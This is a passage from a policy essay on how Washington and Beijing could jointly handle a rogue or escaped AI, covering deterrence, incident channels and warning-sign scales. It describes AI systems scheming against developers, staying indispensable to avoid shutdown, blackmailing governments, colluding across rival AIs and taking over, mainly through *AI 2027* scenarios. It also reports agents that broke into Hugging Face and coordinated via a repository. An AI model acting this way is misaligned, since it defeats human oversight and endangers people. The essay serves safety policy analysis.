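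The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* includes a bargain of this kind, but there the United States has the stronger AI, a superintelligent system that obeys an American committee. China's AI is misaligned, which means its goals differ from those its developers intended. The United States gives China's AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. A government without a stronger AI of its own would be negotiating with a system that might understand the deal much better than the government did.

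### Staying too useful to switch off

A developer may keep using an AI it suspects is rogue if the AI works well and a rival is close behind, so the AI may not need to escape or offer anything. In *AI 2027*, safety researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

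Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which gives officials excellent advice and helps to run the economy. It also convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same claim about the United States. Officials who hear this every day will find it hard to give up the system that promises to protect them. A real AI might be able to persuade them just by repeating Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause.

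This is the most plausible way to exploit the rivalry, because it requires the least of the AI. If the AI is good at its job and the evidence against it is ambiguous, people will keep using it for fear of falling behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay on AI and national security, expect dependence to grow through many sensible decisions, until switching off AI would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. OpenAI and Anthropic largely resumed the training they had paused after the break-ins of summer 2026. They may have been right to resume, but it suggests that a developer under competitive pressure will look for a way to keep going.

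Competition at home adds to the pressure. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each a month behind. A company in that position could lose its lead within weeks of a shutdown, even if China stopped too.

A company is more likely to switch off a suspect model if an older one can do most of its work. A shutdown is also more likely if the company decides in advance what evidence will trigger it, and leaves the decision to people who don't profit from the model. If American officials could see that China had paused, they would lose their strongest argument for carrying on.

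### Moving faster than diplomats

During the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a software repository as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days, about one every six seconds, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people. At that speed, each copy could do 25 days of human work in the 12 hours an official in Washington spent waiting for a counterpart in Beijing to wake up.

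Thinking quickly helps a rogue AI only if it has enough computing power and can reach more machines. Faster thinking can't make a factory build robots 50 times as fast. Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did to reconstruct the break-in. Politics would slow the defenders down, because leaders would still have to decide whether to trust each other. A rogue AI would gain little from this delay if each government could isolate its own networks without consulting the other.

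### Why a government might hide an escape

The government of the country where the AI originated might deceive other countries too. Like Soviet officials after Chernobyl, a government that had lost control of an AI would have reasons to keep quiet, since other countries would blame it for the damage. If it admitted what had happened, its companies could also lose customers, and they could lose their lead if other governments demanded a shutdown or details of the model. Worst of all, a rival could use the admission as a reason to attack.

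A government might know about an AI's escape well before its rival did. California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents to the state government. California's law covers models that evade their developers' control, and it requires a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These laws make it harder for a company to hide an escape from American officials, but those officials could still hide it from Beijing.

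They might also believe that they would catch the AI within days and nobody would need to know. If they were wrong, they would have to admit both the escape and the delay. An AI that had read their messages could threaten to expose them. Hendrycks and colleagues list blackmail among the methods an escaped AI could use, and a government keeping such a secret would be an easy target.

### The threat of sabotage

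*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country cannot safely let a rival race towards superintelligence, because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other countries will therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and secret tampering and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if nothing else works. Since each country expects this, none should dare to race towards superintelligence.

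A government that had just lost control of an AI would find this theory alarming. If American officials warned Beijing, they would confirm one of the two things that are supposed to justify sabotage. The sabotage might also hit the data centres and engineers they needed to fight the AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that the threat of sabotage between rival countries should make escapes rarer. They most want to deter projects in which AIs design their own successors with almost no human involvement, which they think would probably end in a loss of control. They fear that in a race, officials might accept a risk of more than 10%. By comparison, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The threat of sabotage is meant to make countries less willing to take such risks, and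 to give each country enough leverage to demand inspections of its rival's projects.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that governments that fear sabotage would hide more, and would have a reason to understate their progress and spread false information about it. Their rivals may then miss a real danger or attack a harmless project. Arnold is writing about hidden progress, but the same fear would lead a government to hide an AI's escape. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan for inspections is circular, because a country needs to see inside a rival's project to know when to threaten it but is supposed to get that access by making threats.

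Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their theory. They want countries to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and expect rivals who can threaten each other to eventually prefer inspections. This is persuasive about the race in general but less reassuring about an AI's escape, when the AI's home government would have to decide within hours whether to tell a rival that had spent years preparing to attack its data centres.

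A calculation with invented numbers shows how deterrence could push a government either to admit an AI's escape or to hide it. Suppose that a government that admits the escape loses 30 points in blame and lost advantage, plus another 50 if the rival responds with sabotage. If the AI gets away for good, the government loses 200 points. With the rival's help, the chance of that outcome is 5%. If the government hides the escape and the rival finds out, it suffers both the blame and the sabotage.

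| Chance the AI gets away if the government acts alone | Chance the rival discovers a hidden escape | The government should admit it if the chance of sabotage is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 40% | 24% |
| 10% | 80% | 88% |

Officials who are confident of catching the AI will admit its escape only if they think the rival is fairly unlikely to respond with sabotage. If they expect the rival to find out anyway, they will admit the escape even when they think sabotage is likely. Deterrence therefore encourages honesty if it brings better monitoring, but threats alone discourage it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly think that a standoff based on deterrence could be stable only if each side could see much of the other's work, and that early agreements against secret projects may be critical.

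The standoff may never arise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. But even an American official who doubted parts of the theory might decide not to warn Beijing because of a modest chance of an attack.

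Preparing for sabotage could also make a rogue AI more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries threatened with sabotage would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals. Designers would then have more reason to build systems that seek power, although the delay caused by sabotage could give researchers more time to make AI safe. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead favours making American AI resilient enough to survive disruption. A government that expected to survive sabotage might also be less afraid to admit that an AI had escaped.

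### A treaty between AIs

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the rivalry ends in a treaty written by the AIs. In late 2027, China's leader is frightened by evidence that AIs may be misaligned and offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the American president that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. By 2028, the Chinese company's AI has recognised what OpenBrain's Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

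The two AIs then encourage an arms race, and in 2029 they propose that both countries end it by replacing their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1. The two AIs design Consensus-1 together, and it is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the United States replace the old model on all its chips. But Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

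The scenario explains how the AIs can trust each other when the governments can't. If each side gradually installs the jointly designed model, Consensus-1, a side that backs out halfway has to fight the part of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty. The governments could use the same method if they knew how to give an AI the goals they had agreed on. In the story they don't know how, so the monitors can confirm that the chips are running Consensus-1 but can't tell what it will do.

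*AI 2027* is fiction, and Kokotajlo's team say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. It assumes that AIs understand each other's goals far better than people do, and that officials accept almost all of their advice. But it identifies a weakness in some serious proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a rival's data centre without revealing its secrets. This would be very useful, as long as neither country's inspectors were working with the AI they were inspecting. Countries would need a way to check the inspectors without relying on the same models. The team has since published a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which people make the deal early. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in this scenario to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040.

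### When the AI turns on its host

A rogue AI that played governments against each other would take a large risk. If it made a deal with one government and then betrayed it, every other government would learn that it couldn't be trusted to keep its promises. Stalin joined forces with Britain soon after Hitler betrayed him, but he could do so only because the Soviet Union survived the first attack. A country that had given an AI access to its power stations and military networks might not survive a betrayal long enough to find allies.

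If an attack plainly hurt both countries, each would have less reason to suspect the other of ordering it and, as in the earlier payoff example, would need less trust to cooperate. They could still argue about whose laboratory the AI came from, but they would be more likely to agree to stop it.

An AI that understood that a common threat could unite the rival powers would avoid attacking both openly until it no longer had to fear their response. The argument that they would cooperate is therefore most convincing when the AI is impatient or clumsy. The agents of 2026 were mostly clumsy. If the first serious rogue AI is like them, it may do more than any summit to bring the two governments together. They would agree more easily about an AI that damaged hospitals in Ohio and Ningbo in the same week than about one that had spent two years quietly doing a laboratory's best research.

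## Preparing joint action before a crisis

Even if a clumsy rogue AI gave Washington and Beijing a common enemy, officials would have only hours to decide whom to call, what to reveal and which networks to cut off. They could settle much of this in advance. But some preparations would also help either government build better AI or find the other's weaknesses, so the two would have to choose what to prepare together.

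### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues sorted four areas of AI safety research by how much a country would risk by working on them with a rival. They drew on game theory, past cooperation over sensitive technologies and existing proposals to judge each area. They asked whether joint work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than the country itself, or expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. They also asked whether it would give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software.

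| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Safer |
| Protocols | An agreed definition of an AI incident | A government could push for standards that favour its own companies | Safer |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival could use it to build more capable AI | Riskier |
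| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can hack | The tests could show how to bring out dangerous abilities | Riskier |

Verification is safer because it only confirms or refutes a claim one side has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty. Protocols are also safer, since they mostly record what both sides already know.

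Verification still has risks, because a country that helps design a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Shared tests might also help rivals make their models more capable. Developers can use a good test of hacking ability to measure how close they are to a model that hacks well, and testers often know tricks for getting the best out of a model. One such trick, telling models to "think step by step", greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues reply that many tests are harmless, and that joint tests of the software that monitors and restrains AI do not seem to carry the same risk. This is encouraging because governments worried about a rogue AI need good monitoring software,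 but a list of what the monitors miss would also be useful to an AI trying to evade them.

### Where the two countries already agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars to find subjects for official talks. The team collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people. They labelled 430 passages by risk or policy and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Two researchers graded each subject separately and then discussed their disagreements, but the team did not calculate how consistent its labelling was.

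The overlap between Chinese and American documents was strong on making AI reliable, telling users how it works, consulting widely and using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Chinese documents showed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but American documents discussed this much more. The overlap was weak on disclosing information about AI systems, which governments and companies would have to do for an incident channel to work.

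So the two countries agreed most on ordinary product safety and less on what would matter in an emergency. The study is also dated, because it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded.

Chinese concern has probably grown since then. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, notes that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a worry. The two countries have also used similar thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and a Chinese framework has a special tier for systems near that threshold, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

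Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss testing models for abilities that threaten national security, though Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the riskier areas. The governments could avoid this risk by agreeing on what no model should be able to do while keeping their own tests secret.

### Shared warning signs

Intelligence agencies often list in advance the signs that would precede an attack, then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology. They list seven signs:

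- scheming
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

They combine these signs into a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, or a single case that shows at least three of the signs. At level 5, controls have failed and the AI is causing large-scale harm.

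The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard the scale could be to apply. The agents were in an internal test, which suggests level 1. But they broke into a real company, obtained passwords and coordinated without permission, which suggests level 4. Washington and Beijing could each choose the rating that suited them. If they rated several past incidents together now, they would discover such disagreements before an emergency.

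Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that a system may already be widely used by level 4, so governments would need to alert each other earlier. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes sending an alert even for a near miss if it reveals a risk that other developers or countries share. *Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, would instead require a report within 48 hours of an incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs over $200,000 or disrupts critical infrastructure for more than an hour. An AI quietly copying itself onto a shipping firm's servers might not meet any of these thresholds.

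In April 2026, three American researchers presented the warning signs in Shanghai and Beijing. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports finding a basis for structured talks, but does not report that either government adopted the method. American officials may need persuading too. Two crisis exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what losing control of an AI would involve, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* web page.

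### Emergency plans at home

Each country can do much of the preparation alone. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers decide in advance when to escalate an incident and rehearse doing so. They want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect employees who raise concerns and keep track of computing power. They also want fast, flexible containment measures, because firewalls and malware detection may not stop a capable AI. Like the measures RAND's players looked for, most of these would make sense whoever was behind an attack, and they would give a rival little advantage.

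*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed similar steps for the United States, including regular drills, inspectors based inside AI companies and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of its scenarios, a company's employees are alarmed by a new model but don't know whom in the government to tell. Washington would then have no warning to pass on, even if it had a perfect hotline to Beijing.

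China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh. In September 2025, two US senators introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy might evaluate loss of control as a possible AI incident.

Publishing a detailed plan would help an AI prepare, but a secret plan to cut foreign connections could alarm the other side when it took effect. The two governments could exchange outlines of their plans and keep the technical details to themselves. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends a modest step, frequent meetings where technical experts from both governments share information without either side having to give something up in return.

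### Red lines and genuine threats

Scientists have been more ambitious than governments. Since 2023, Chinese and Western researchers have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Beijing Statement of 2024 set "red lines" for AI, which included copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. Later that year in Venice, the researchers called for research on verification and for agreements under which national authorities would prepare for AI emergencies together.

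Like the weapons scientists who visited each other's laboratories, these researchers cannot commit their governments. The agreement that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 contains none of the red lines.

Unofficial talks sometimes lead to official ones. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and the two sides have produced three reports on terminology. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting of 2024, although that meeting achieved little.

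Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five goals for the two governments. One was to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from China's state broadcaster. The think tank offered no definition of its own, but suggested that the governments start with a narrow one and expand it later. Its main concern was loss of control. The technical briefing it proposed on the Hugging Face incident would be a good test of the definition, because both sides could say whether the incident met it.

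The governments adopted about two of the five proposals, by agreeing to the AI incident channel and another exchange in November. In their published texts, they did not define what counts as a genuine threat, promise to publish research on controlling AI, or express the two presidents' concern about loss of control.

The think tank proposes that the United States publish some of its research on controlling AI even if China does not reciprocate, since safer Chinese models would also protect Americans. This is reasonable for some research, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety techniques can also improve performance. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful.

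People who want AI development to slow down worry that a hotline could let both governments say they had dealt with the danger while their companies carried on as before. The think tank wanted the September talks to discuss "pacing the frontier" (deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI), but the governments' published results do not mention it.

One reply is that setting up a hotline needn't prevent further agreements. In August 1963, the month the Moscow–Washington line opened, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the two superpowers also went on building missiles for years, so the worry has some basis. A better reply is that a working channel would produce a record of near misses that people who want a slowdown could use.

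### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the two governments had agreed on a protocol before an American company's agents reached the hospital group in Ohio, the shipping firm in Ningbo and the university in Frankfurt. The timetable below is invented.

At hour 0, the company's security staff detect traffic to the hospital group and match it to a model in testing. Under the protocol, they must call a government duty officer within an hour, even if they don't know how far the agents have spread. The company's lawyers may want to wait until they know more, so the protocol should protect companies from punishment for false alarms. The longest delay could come before hour 0, as it did for OpenAI in July, because no protocol can start until somebody connects the break-in with the model.

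At hour 2, Washington sends Beijing a first notice on a standard form. It gives the time of discovery, the networks affected, whether anyone still controls the system and what the Americans are doing about it. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any question. Washington does not use the form to assign blame or make requests. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel and have civilian agencies run it, with technical experts at both ends. They note that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

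The notice could stall in Washington if a political appointee has to approve it, or in Beijing if the officer who receives it has no authority to wake anyone. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency, distinguishes continuous information sharing from formal incident reports. A channel used every week to share information would be more likely to be staffed when an incident report arrived.

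Officials on each side may fear that the other will use notices for propaganda. Beijing could publish an American notice as proof that American companies are reckless, and Washington could send a stream of notices about Chinese open-weight models. The protocol could require both sides to keep notices secret for 72 hours and to leave out accusations. A government that broke these rules could expect to receive fewer warnings, which might be enough to protect notices about small incidents. In a disaster, Beijing might decide that the publicity was worth more than future warnings, so the Americans should write every notice on the assumption that it will leak.

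In hour 4, the Americans send evidence that Chinese engineers can check without seeing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company sends a list of infected machines and a hash of each program its agents have been installing. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files produce the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct a program from its hash. If the engineers in Ningbo find a file with a matching hash, they know that the Americans identified the right program.

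If the hashes don't match, the engineers learn very little, because an AI can change the hash by changing a single character of its program. The company would then also have to describe how the agents behave, which reveals more. The evidence could be held up if American intelligence agencies objected to the list, or if the shipping firm didn't want officials looking through its servers. And if the agents had copied the weights themselves to Ningbo, the Chinese engineers would already have what the company most wanted to protect. Washington would have no good way to check whether Beijing had kept a promise to delete them.

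At hour 8, the company stops the model on its own machines. American and Chinese authorities then disconnect the listed servers at the same minute, so that copies in one country have no time to react to the shutdown in the other. The hospitals in Ohio switch to backup systems they have already tested. Germany gets the same notice and timetable, because copies left in Frankfurt could reinfect both countries.

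If the AI has reached large data centres, each government will hesitate to be the first to switch off its own. They could shut down in steps and check each other's electricity use after each one. The less they trust each other, the more steps they would want, which would give the AI more time to spread. Suppose each side would lose 20 points from a full shutdown. With ten equal steps, each would risk only 2 points at a time. But if each step took 20 minutes, the process would last more than three hours. An AI that doubled its copies every half hour, with nothing slowing it down, would have about 100 times as many by the end. With two steps, it would have only about 2.5 times as many, but each government would risk 10 points at a time.

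At hour 24, both governments announce that an AI has escaped and that neither of them ordered it to attack, and they tell people what to do. They leave out how they are detecting the AI, because it may read the statement. The statement could easily stall over a single word, as the G7's statement on COVID-19 did, so the two governments could agree on most of the text in advance and leave blanks for the details. They may have to publish early, since patients in Ohio will notice that their hospital's computers are down.

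The governments would then need to review what happened. Godek and Elmgren include such reviews in the standing dialogue they propose, which they model on talks between the two countries' militaries about safety at sea. At hour 4, the company could prepare for the review by sending Beijing a hash of its complete activity log, but not the log itself. If it handed over the log a month later, Chinese engineers could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the log since hour 4. They could not use it to check whether the company had recorded everything.
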